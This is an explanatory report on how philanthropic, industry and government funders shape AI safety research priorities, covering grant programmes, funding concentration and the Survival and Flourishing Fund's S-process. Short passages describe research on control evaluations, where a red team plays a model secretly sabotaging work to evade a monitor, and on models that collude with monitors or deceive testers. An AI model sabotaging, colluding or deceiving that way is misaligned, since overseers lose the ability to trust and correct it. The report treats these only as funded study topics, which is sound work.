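# Philanthropic and industry funders and the priorities of AI safety research

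## Who pays for AI safety research and how a funder steers it

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or goals their makers did not intend. It includes tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and methods for stopping an AI agent that has departed from its instructions. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general models and do a good deal of this research themselves. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations do it too. Governments fund some of their work, and a few private donors fund much of the rest.

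Three groups could set the priorities of AI safety research. Scientists can draft a shared agenda of what they think is most urgent, governments can build public programmes around chosen problems, and private funders can offer grants for the work they want. The groups overlap a good deal, since companies and philanthropists help fund government programmes and their staff help draft the scientists' agendas.

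### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety research should tackle. The meeting led to Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues' *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A planning committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, first prepared a consultation draft. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs and 33 governments back, and on more than a dozen earlier agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Every participant received the draft, and several rounds of written and in-person comments followed. The writers aimed to keep the points on which diverse researchers broadly agreed.

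"The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities" sorts the field into three areas. Risk assessment uses audits, benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities to find out how severe and how likely a harm is. Development covers specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and verifying the result before release. Control means monitoring a system once people are using it and intervening when it misbehaves. The paper does not cover research on AI policy.

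An agenda this broad gives a funder wide discretion. Nearly any technical project fits into one of the three areas, and agreement that all three matter does not settle how to divide a budget among them. Funders also took part in the process. The 2025 participants included Michael Belinsky, then at the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies.

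A second meeting in May 2026 produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which the 2025 version had treated as part of control. The writers separated it because, they said, a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Meserole now sat on the steering committee, and the contributors included Jaan Tallinn, an investor and one of the field's largest private donors. The consensus gives its writers no direct control over money, but they hope it will "inform research funding".

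### Two public programmes with private money in them

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, runs the Alignment Project. This fund supports research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend and to stay under human control. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15m. Its backers at the time included public bodies such as Canada's AI safety institute, philanthropies, and two companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined, and the fund had grown to £27m. OpenAI supplied £5.6m of that, about a fifth.

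According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications in the first round. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or roughly one in thirteen of those submitted. The average award works out at about £450,000.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage selection process. Assessors first scored short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to improve its plan with a "research sponsor", an expert assigned by UK AISI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and the rules kept the sponsors off the final panel. An advisory board guided the fund's general strategy. Its members include Bengio, whose non-profit, LawZero, is among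 the 60 grantees. This overlap suggests how small the circle of recognised experts is. It is not evidence that Bengio influenced the award, because the advisers' published role was strategy and other people assessed the proposals.

The guidance also lets each backer "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only lets UK AISI fund more projects that have already passed review. The two statements can both be true, because OpenAI joined after the reviewers had done most of their work and did not have to score applications. OpenAI did steer in a weaker sense, by picking this fund and this subject for its $7.5m.

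UK AISI at first planned to open another round of its fund, *The Alignment Project*, in summer 2026. It later wrote on the fund's page that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to run other academic grants. It has also offered smaller awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project.

A US programme separated funding from selection more strictly. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US federal funder of basic science, launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The programme planned to spend $20m over two years, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5m grant towards it. Under the rules in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF ran the peer review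 and made the awards. The private partners could observe, and could read the reviews with the reviewers' names removed, but their employees could not take part in any proposal.

NSF reported that the first awards gave $10.9m to 11 projects. Most dealt with robots, vehicles, power grids or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Only one summary, for a project at Harvard, mentioned generative systems like ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy had helped to put safety on NSF's list of topics, but the projects look like the work of NSF's usual community of engineers. A private donor acting alone might well have chosen different projects.

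### The means of steering

Funders steer research most visibly by listing the topics they want studied. A funder issues a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for applications on named subjects, as Open Philanthropy did on a large scale in 2025. Such a list also excludes some research. NSF ruled out work on securing systems against adversaries, which many people would count as AI safety. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the Alignment Project to two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. A researcher who studies fraud by human users of AI would have to find another funder or change the project.

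A funder can leave the topics open and still steer research by choosing who evaluates the proposals. At NSF, a programme officer usually picks three to ten outside experts to review each proposal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Tallinn's money, recruits temporary evaluators and uses a procedure called the S-process to turn their estimates into grant amounts. The choice of evaluators partly determines which proposals get funded, because people disagree about which dangers are serious and which methods might work.

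The size and duration of a grant affect who applies and what work they can do. NSF offered up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5m over four, long enough to train a doctoral student. AI Forge, a newer programme that NSF runs with the US defence research agency DARPA, makes one-year awards of about $1.5m, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of the field's funders by the online grant platform Manifund. The training organisation BlueDot Impact gives up to $20,000 after an average wait of five days, which suits a person trying out an idea. Coefficient Giving has granted more than $70m over two years to one research group, Redwood Research. Payment terms also affect who applies. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, so a group without reserves may struggle to accept a grant.

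Some experiments require large amounts of computing power or access to the most capable models, so a funder who supplies these in effect decides which experiments can happen. OpenAI describes such work as often difficult for independent researchers. Amazon Web Services provides computing power to the Alignment Project's grantees. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing resources worth $250m to British research over five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The pledge is for research on the safety and security of AI agents, so Nvidia has also chosen the topic.

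Funders can also create the organisations they want to support. In active grantmaking, a funder finds a gap, designs a project and recruits people to run it. Coefficient Giving is doing something close to this with Project Tailwind, which opened in September 2026. It is seeking founders, has listed initiatives it would like to see, and is offering sums from $200,000 to more than $200m. Halcyon Futures, another backer of the Alignment Project, says it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies.

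Finally, a funder can stop paying. It rarely has to explain in public why it didn't renew a grant, and for an organisation with one main donor the decision can be final. Withdrawals sometimes do become public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled a grant recommendation three days after announcing it, citing public statements by the researcher that it found objectionable. More often a programme lapses, as when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, paused its doctoral fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reassessed it.

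### How much money, and from whom

How much a funder can steer research depends on how many other funders a rejected applicant can turn to. Manifund keeps a table of the main non-government funders, last updated on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
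| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with its own funds | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | British non-profit that pools several donors' money | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant platform, new in 2026 | $0 | $45m |
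| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small grants | $0 | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10m |
| Manifund | Online grant platform | $6m | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $4m |

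These numbers are rough because many are best guesses from public information and some money is counted twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which then makes its own grants. Manifund does not think the double counting changes the overall picture. The rows include training, events and policy work as well as research, and Coefficient Giving's billion is its allocation to catastrophic risks in general.

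The table can still be used to calculate funder concentration, the degree to which a field's money comes from one or a few sources. The columns total $566m for 2025 and $1.85bn for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%, even though its own giving more than doubles. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squares of every funder's share. It equals 1 for a single funder and 1/n for n equal funders. For 2025 the index is about 0.54, of which Coefficient Giving alone contributes 0.72² ≈ 0.52. For 2026 it is about 0.33. The field therefore goes from the equivalent of about 1.9 equal funders to about 3.

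Much of that fall depends on money that nobody has yet reported spending. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130m in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had published no list of recipients. Longview's $200m figure comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down; in 2025 it directed just over $75m to all causes together. If the table used $130m for the OpenAI Foundation and $75m for Longview, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be 62% and the index about 0.41. Counting by donor instead of by organisation also raises the concentration a little, because Moskovitz is paying for $29m of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and part of Lightcone Commons' first round. By any of these counts, the field is less concentrated than in 2025, but Coefficient Giving still provides more than half of the listed money.

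The table doesn't include government programmes, but adding them would change little at their present size. The Alignment Project's entire £27m is about $36m (at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution), which is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

The larger omission is what AI companies spend on safety internally. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, and it gave a snapshot of its own. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This figure covers one week at one company and leaves out salaries, so it cannot be converted to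 dollars and compared with the grants.

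## Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the money in Manifund's table, so its choice of topics affects more researchers than any other donor's. It grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, according to Manifund. In early 2025 it published a long list of research topics and invited anyone to apply, but by autumn 2026 it was looking for people to found organisations it thought were missing. Some of its individual grants were by then larger than the whole budget of the 2025 call.

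### The 2025 call for technical research

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that it expected to spend about $40m on technical research over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) asked applicants to begin with a 300-word expression of interest, which staff expected to answer within two weeks. Promising applicants then sent a research plan and a budget. For a small grant, these documents and a short video call would usually be enough, and staff aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5m and could pay for anything from computing costs to a new research organisation.

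The call listed 21 research areas in five clusters. Open Philanthropy starred the areas it was especially eager to fund and used a dagger to mark those where it would set a high bar for funding.

| Cluster | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
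| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the stars went to experiments on existing language models, such as control evaluations. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a detailed guide to the 21 areas, describes these evaluations as a game between two teams. The researchers choose tasks that resemble valuable work but would also give a malicious AI system a chance to do harm. A blue team builds safeguards around the model, such as a second model that checks its output. A red team decides how the model would act if it were secretly trying to sabotage the work, and tries to achieve a harmful aim before the blue team shuts the model down. Because the red team chooses the malicious behavior, the experiment can test the safeguards even if no current model has harmful intentions.

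The guide also set criteria for research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules. Open Philanthropy wanted cases in which the model competently pursued a forbidden goal. It did not want hallucinations or honest mistakes, because it expected those to become rarer as models improved. It also cared more about accidental misbehaviour than about deliberate attacks by users, such as criminals manipulating chatbots.

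Open Philanthropy gave daggers to three areas: new model designs that would be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots", meaning entirely new ways to align AI systems far more capable than people. It thought the first two each had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that moonshots had failed to make clear progress. It added that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals in these areas from misguided ones, and advised applicants with a choice of topics to pick something else.

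This advice is in tension with the call's account of the danger. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was far from confident that any existing technique would still work on superhuman systems, and that the remaining problems seemed to require fundamental research. Much of that research would fall under moonshots or conceptual work. The call left some room for such research. Moonshot applicants could get a planning grant of three or six months to develop a full proposal, and the two more theoretical areas under "trust from first principles" had no dagger.

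Open Philanthropy described the areas on its list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and said they were not meant to be objectively the most important ones. A funder has good reason to stay with subjects it can judge, but this kind of bias can reinforce itself, because researchers in unfamiliar areas win fewer grants and publish less, so their areas remain unfamiliar.

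### The call and the Singapore Consensus

Open Philanthropy published its list about two months before the Singapore meeting, so the list could not have been based on the consensus. Nearly all of its 21 areas still fit somewhere in the consensus. For example, tests of whether a model can hide dangerous abilities fall under risk assessment, new training methods under development, and monitors that read a model's internal activity under control.

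The call left out a lot that the Singapore group included. It had no area for societal resilience or for working out how an AI system should behave, which the consensus treats as part of development. Open Philanthropy mostly took the developers' rules as given and funded research on whether models follow them. Its separate calls for AI governance and for tests of AI capabilities partly filled some of these gaps. The governance call also covered policy research, which the consensus leaves out.

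The consensus has no equivalent of the stars and daggers because its writers had no budget to divide. Open Philanthropy had to choose what to fund, and it relied on a handful of evaluators and technical advisers to do so. Its staff invited comments on their priorities when they posted the guide on an online forum, but the call for proposals was already open by then.

### What the calls paid for

According to Good Ventures, awards from the 2025 call include $1.1m for Redwood Research to work with outside researchers on related projects. Carnegie Mellon University got $584,108 over two years for robust unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that nobody can recover it. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* (2025) names Virginia Smith and Steven Wu as the project's leaders. Good Ventures also reports that Meridian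 got $396,000 to extend a paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated ways.

TDAI (2025), Ohio State University's data analytics institute, announced that the computer scientist Huan Sun had won two grants in 2025. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026) puts the university's total from Coefficient Giving at over $800,000. The money is for research on failures of generalisation, unintended behaviour by AI agents, and language models that collude with the systems monitoring them. Even if all of it came through the call, the awards described so far add up to only about $2.9m of the planned $40m, which is too little to tell whether the starred areas received most of the money.

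The funder's interests have changed since an earlier call, through which it recommended about $14.5m in April 2022 for alignment projects on deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients, most of them at universities. Fourteen were working on either truthful and honest AI or better ways to train models with human feedback. Neither topic had its own area in 2025, when Open Philanthropy was more concerned with models that might deliberately deceive the people testing them.

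### From open calls to active grantmaking

Even in 2025, the $40m planned for the technical call was about a quarter of the technical AI safety team's grants. The team made more than $150m in grants that year, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by MATS, a research training programme that places junior grantmakers with the team. The call closed to new applicants on schedule in April 2025, though staff considered some late and revised submissions until July.

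In a May 2026 hiring post, Coefficient Giving said it was putting more effort into active grantmaking because it saw many gaps for which it had received no good applications. For example, its staff wanted a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and Coefficient Giving said it had to close a call for proposals to make the change. This was probably the governance call, which closed on 25 January 2026 according to its *Request for Proposals*.

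The change has a drawback for researchers. An open call can bring in ideas that the funder has never considered, and a researcher without connections can apply in 300 words. When staff decide what is missing and look for someone to build it, the choice of projects depends more on their own view of the field. However, an open call is little help if nobody applies to do the work.

Coefficient Giving has also sped up its grantmaking. The head of its AI and biosecurity work wrote in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff have shortened their investigations too. They took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10m to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Most of the grants above $20m that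 the organisation has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

The statement gives two main reasons for the hurry. The first is that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on a vast scale, may arrive within a few years. The second is that Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donors, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use new money well. The statement's author is uncertain about the forecasts but thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if AI developed more slowly.

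Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) takes this approach furthest. Like the 2025 call, it is open to anyone, but it seeks founders for "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Coefficient Giving thinks many suitable people now work at frontier AI companies and could do more good by starting something themselves. The most funding it offers is over forty times the typical maximum in 2025.

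### Resolution

The $160m grant to Resolution is an example of the new approach. Researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small research group, started the non-profit in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, leads it. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

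Resolution argues that most alignment methods at AI companies are reactive, meaning that they work on the cases people have tried but give no principled reason to expect the same behaviour in cases nobody can test in advance. One approach its founders are taking to find such reasons is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can spot mistakes. They hope to prove, under simplified assumptions, that enough training with a method like this would make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare. Another approach is singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that Timaeus uses to study how neural networks change as they learn. Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of the research, with proofs and experiments as separate checks on their work. The founders say that each of these plans could fail.

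The grant consists of a $108m base and a further $52m that depends on Resolution's hiring success and its need for computing power, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Neither condition concerns research results. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmed grant. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now.

Coefficient Giving's base grant to Resolution alone is three times the size of the entire Alignment Project, a fund that Resolution's founders from UK AISI had helped to run. UK AISI took roughly seven months from opening the fund to making awards, and divided the money among 60 projects.

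There are arguments for a grant of this size. Resolution's founders expect work on one line of research to help solve problems in others, which happens faster when people work together every day. They also think a large organisation can better afford the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their most capable models. They acknowledge, however, that experienced researchers are scarce and that Resolution may hire people who would otherwise have led smaller groups. It also has no plans to train researchers who still need much supervision. It hopes to offset some of these drawbacks by passing on a small part of the grant to others.

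The grant is also surprising because Open Philanthropy's 2025 call warned applicants away from moonshots. Seventeen months later, the funder's largest technical grant went to a theory-heavy organisation that aims to align superintelligence. This is not quite a reversal, since the call allowed moonshots from people with a strong record and listed singular learning theory among its examples of useful theory. AI systems have also become much better at mathematics since then, which makes Resolution's plan more practical. Still, a researcher who saw the daggers in 2025 and chose another subject had little reason to expect so much money for such work so soon.

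### Why the published totals differ

In its September statement, Coefficient Giving reported committing $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and supporting new researchers and organisations). It expected to commit more than $1bn in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Other published figures for 2025 are lower or higher because they count different things.

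| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over $150m | Grants by the technical AI safety team alone |
| $351m | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| $409m | Manifund's estimate in its table of funders |
| Over $1bn | All causes, including global health and animal welfare |

The last figure comes from the annual letter by Coefficient Giving's chief executive. Manifund's estimate probably includes the $65m that Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity in 2025, since that sum and the $351m add up to $416m. If so, its share of the AI money in 2025 was about 69%, instead of the 72% implied by Manifund's table.

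The amount committed in a year also differs from the amount spent. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, will receive its latest $68m over three years, but the whole sum can count towards the year of the decision. Totals added up from public records will differ from both, because those records include only published grants.

### The argument over concentration

Some of the sharpest criticism came in replies to the May hiring post. One commenter, who had worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could each put another $10m to good use. The commenter asked why Coefficient Giving said that a shortage of grantmakers was holding it back if these organisations still lacked money.

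Coefficient Giving replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may be trying to diversify its funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer. It may have a use for more money that does not meet Coefficient Giving's standard for funding. Or Coefficient Giving's staff may not have time to evaluate it soon. These reasons explain the gaps, but the last one also supports the critic's worry, because when one donor provides most of the money, a shortage of staff at that donor can delay work that the donor itself thinks is good.

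Other commenters doubted the funder's taste. One pointed out that the successful young hires Coefficient Giving had mentioned had all studied at Harvard or Oxford. Another thought its past grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight and wanted a public account of what had gone wrong. A specialist in human intelligence amplification (making people smarter to handle problems like AI) had asked staff whether it was worth applying for a job and heard nothing back. These individual comments are weak evidence about the grants as a whole. The daggers are better evidence of how much one funder's taste can matter, because Open Philanthropy itself said it might be unable to judge proposals in the areas marked with them.

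David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, has made a broader accusation from outside the field. He blamed public distrust of AI on a $1bn "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI's existential risks. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest, and concludes that the movement is "a top down one".

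Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated, and the sums have grown since. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit as much in one year as Weiss-Blatt attributed to all these donors together. But a map of funding cannot show that the groups coordinate, or that they would hold other views without the money. Sacks's evidence for an effect on the public is weaker still. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for the poll to reveal the effect of donations.

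Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern about AI's risks, and that it also values AI's benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (a movement many of these donors belong to), told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the donors' main concerns. If donors had manufactured public distrust, it would probably match their own fears more closely. Adelstein also argued that a risk is no less serious because rich people believe in it. That is true, but it does not address the narrower complaint that a few rich people decide which risks get studied.

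Coefficient Giving's defenders can argue that it dominates the field because other donors stayed away. The figures for 2025 largely support this, since the next largest funder in Manifund's table gave $60m. Applicants did have alternatives, however. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the original text of the technical call, referred them to Schmidt Sciences, several UK AISI programmes and two smaller non-profits. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy (2025) was also publicly arguing for more philanthropy in AI safety. It is harder to know whether some donors had stayed away because they assumed that Open Philanthropy would pay.

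Funding has diversified less than some announcements suggest. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI named several principal supporters for its 2025 commitments. But Open Philanthropy alone granted it $28,675,000 over three years that September, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. If the total was close to $30m, that one grant made up about 95% of it. FAR.AI also evaluates and funds other researchers, but the money for this comes from a $12m Open Philanthropy grant, according to its page *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety*.

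The case for speed is stronger, because transformative AI may be only a few years away. If it is, deciding in six weeks instead of seven months could matter a great deal, and Coefficient Giving has shown that it can decide that fast. But speed doesn't require one dominant funder, since several independent funders could each decide quickly and their mistakes would be less likely to coincide. Reducing approval to two people also gives each grantmaker's judgement more weight, and Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30m in the first year.

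New donors may change AI safety funding less than their money would suggest, because Coefficient Giving advises many donors. It changed its name partly to reflect that work (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and by May 2026 it was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. If Coefficient Giving turns down an applicant, these funders may hear the same opinion and, if they follow it, turn the applicant down too.

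## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences

Applicants rejected by Coefficient Giving can still try donors who choose grants differently. Jaan Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a rotating group of evaluators does much of the choosing. Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, picks a topic and funds mostly academics to work on it.

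### The S-process step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects and evaluates applications and donors pay for the grants it recommends. It began in 2019 with about $2m from Tallinn, given through another charity. Its co-founder Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, helped develop the S-process (the S stands for "simulation").

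To be evaluated in a funding round, an applicant normally first needs a Speculation Grant, a quick advance approved by one of the fund's "Speculators". Tallinn or an adviser to the fund chooses the Speculators. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had such a grant, so the Speculators largely control which applications are evaluated.

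The fund's temporary evaluators, called Recommenders, then study the applications. For each applicant, they draw a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good they estimate the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve usually falls, because the first $100,000 may keep a project running while the tenth $100,000 only makes its finances more comfortable. The Recommenders discuss their estimates and revise them. Tallinn draws similar curves for the Recommenders, based on how valuable he thinks it is to let each of them direct the next dollar.

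Software then simulates the spending. Each dollar goes to the Recommender whom Tallinn values most at that point, and that Recommender's curves determine which applicant receives it. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, stressed in an interview with Chen (*Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*) that the donor decides last. Tallinn can see what a given sum would fund before committing it, and can then adjust the final amounts.

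Suppose two Recommenders, Ann and Ben, are evaluating a project on monitoring AI systems and a project on theory. The table uses invented numbers to show the value each Recommender sees in each successive $100,000 for a project, and the value Tallinn sees in letting each Recommender direct that money.

| | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's value for monitoring | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
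| Ann's value for theory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's value for monitoring | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben's value for theory | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Tallinn's value for Ann | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Tallinn's value for Ben | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

If the budget is $400,000, Tallinn's four highest values are 10 for Ann, 8 for Ben, 7 for Ann and 6 for Ben, so the two Recommenders take turns.

1. Ann gives $100,000 to monitoring (10 against 0).
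2. Ben would also have started with monitoring, but Ann has already paid for its first $100,000. Its second is worth only 5 to Ben, so Ben funds theory (8).
3. Ann gives monitoring its second $100,000 (9 against 0).
4. Ben gives theory its second $100,000 (6 against 4).

Each project ends up with $200,000. If the software had averaged Ann's and Ben's values instead, monitoring would have received the whole budget, because even its fourth $100,000 has an average value of 5, while theory's first has 4. The fund designed the S-process to favour grants that at least one Recommender is excited about over grants that everyone finds acceptable. It also lets the average direct some of the money, through a "Synthetic Mean Recommender".

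If Tallinn added another $100,000, it would go to monitoring, because the next-highest value is 4, for Ann. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports the same kind of calculation for a real round. The testing organisation METR would have received $220,000 more if the round had had an extra $5m, and $1.21m more if it had had an extra $15m. The fund published these figures to help other donors find organisations that could use money.

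The S-process can also reward dishonesty. Suppose Tallinn trusted Ben a little more than Ann, so that Ben went first. If Ben were honest, monitoring would get $300,000 and theory $100,000. If Ben pretended that monitoring was worthless, Ann would pay for all of it, and the projects would get $200,000 each. Ben would actually value the second split at 28 and the first at 26. Habryka sees the donor's last move as a safeguard, because a donor who reads the Recommenders' reasoning can give less to anyone who seems to be gaming the system.

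### The 2025 round

Twelve Recommenders took part in 2025, six in a Main Track and three each in a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. The Freedom Track focused on ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track on ways to use AI to empower disadvantaged people. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the round's recommendations totalled $34.33m, well above the fund's estimate of $10m to $20m. The previous round's total was $19.86m, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

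The money went to 89 organisations. According to an outside count, about $29.4m of it, or 86%, went to AI and $2.6m to biosecurity. The AI money paid for much besides technical research. The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts, received the largest recommendation, $2.0m, followed by the AI Policy Institute with $1.6m. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism received $783,000.

The round also funded conceptual research of the kind Open Philanthropy had marked with a dagger in its 2025 call. The Recommenders gave $593,000 to the Eisenstat Research Program and $244,000 to two projects of a network for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and choose. Such an application needs one strong supporter among the Recommenders, as the theory project did in the example.

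About $9.7m of the total came as matching pledges, which an organisation can collect only by raising money elsewhere. Organisations chose their own matching rates, and those that accepted a pledge got a boost in the simulation. The pledges are meant to make grantees less dependent on a single donor, but a group that is new or unpopular with other donors may struggle to collect them.

### Tallinn's priorities and conflicts of interest

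Tallinn publishes a list of philanthropic priorities. According to Manifund's summary, it consists of ways to restrict AI, such as speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, and constructive work, such as safety specifications, AI that assists human intelligence and controls built into hardware. Applicants see the list, and Speculators are supposed to take it into account, but Recommenders may fund work outside it. In 2025 they recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a fertility company. At least two Recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation, as the rules allow.

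Tallinn has more influence through the choice of Recommenders and the weight each one gets. The fund and its donors draw up the list of candidates together. In 2025 the three Freedom Track Recommenders directed $14.0m, although the fund had estimated $2m to $4m for their track. The three Fairness Track Recommenders directed $1.8m, about an eighth as much. Since Tallinn's curves set how much each Recommender directs, the gap probably reflects Tallinn's view of the Recommenders' judgement as well as the quality of the applications. Tallinn can also make grants that the S-process did not endorse.

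Many Recommenders know the applicants well, and some work for them. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who both served in the Main Track in 2025, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The round recommended $1.6m for MIRI, its third-largest award. The fund's announcement includes no rule for such cases. Only $46,000 of MIRI's award came from the Main Track, and nearly all the rest came from the Freedom Track. This split is what one would expect if Bourgon and Soares had stayed out of the decision, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the fund publishes totals for each track, not each person. Three of the twelve Recommenders also remained anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their ties.

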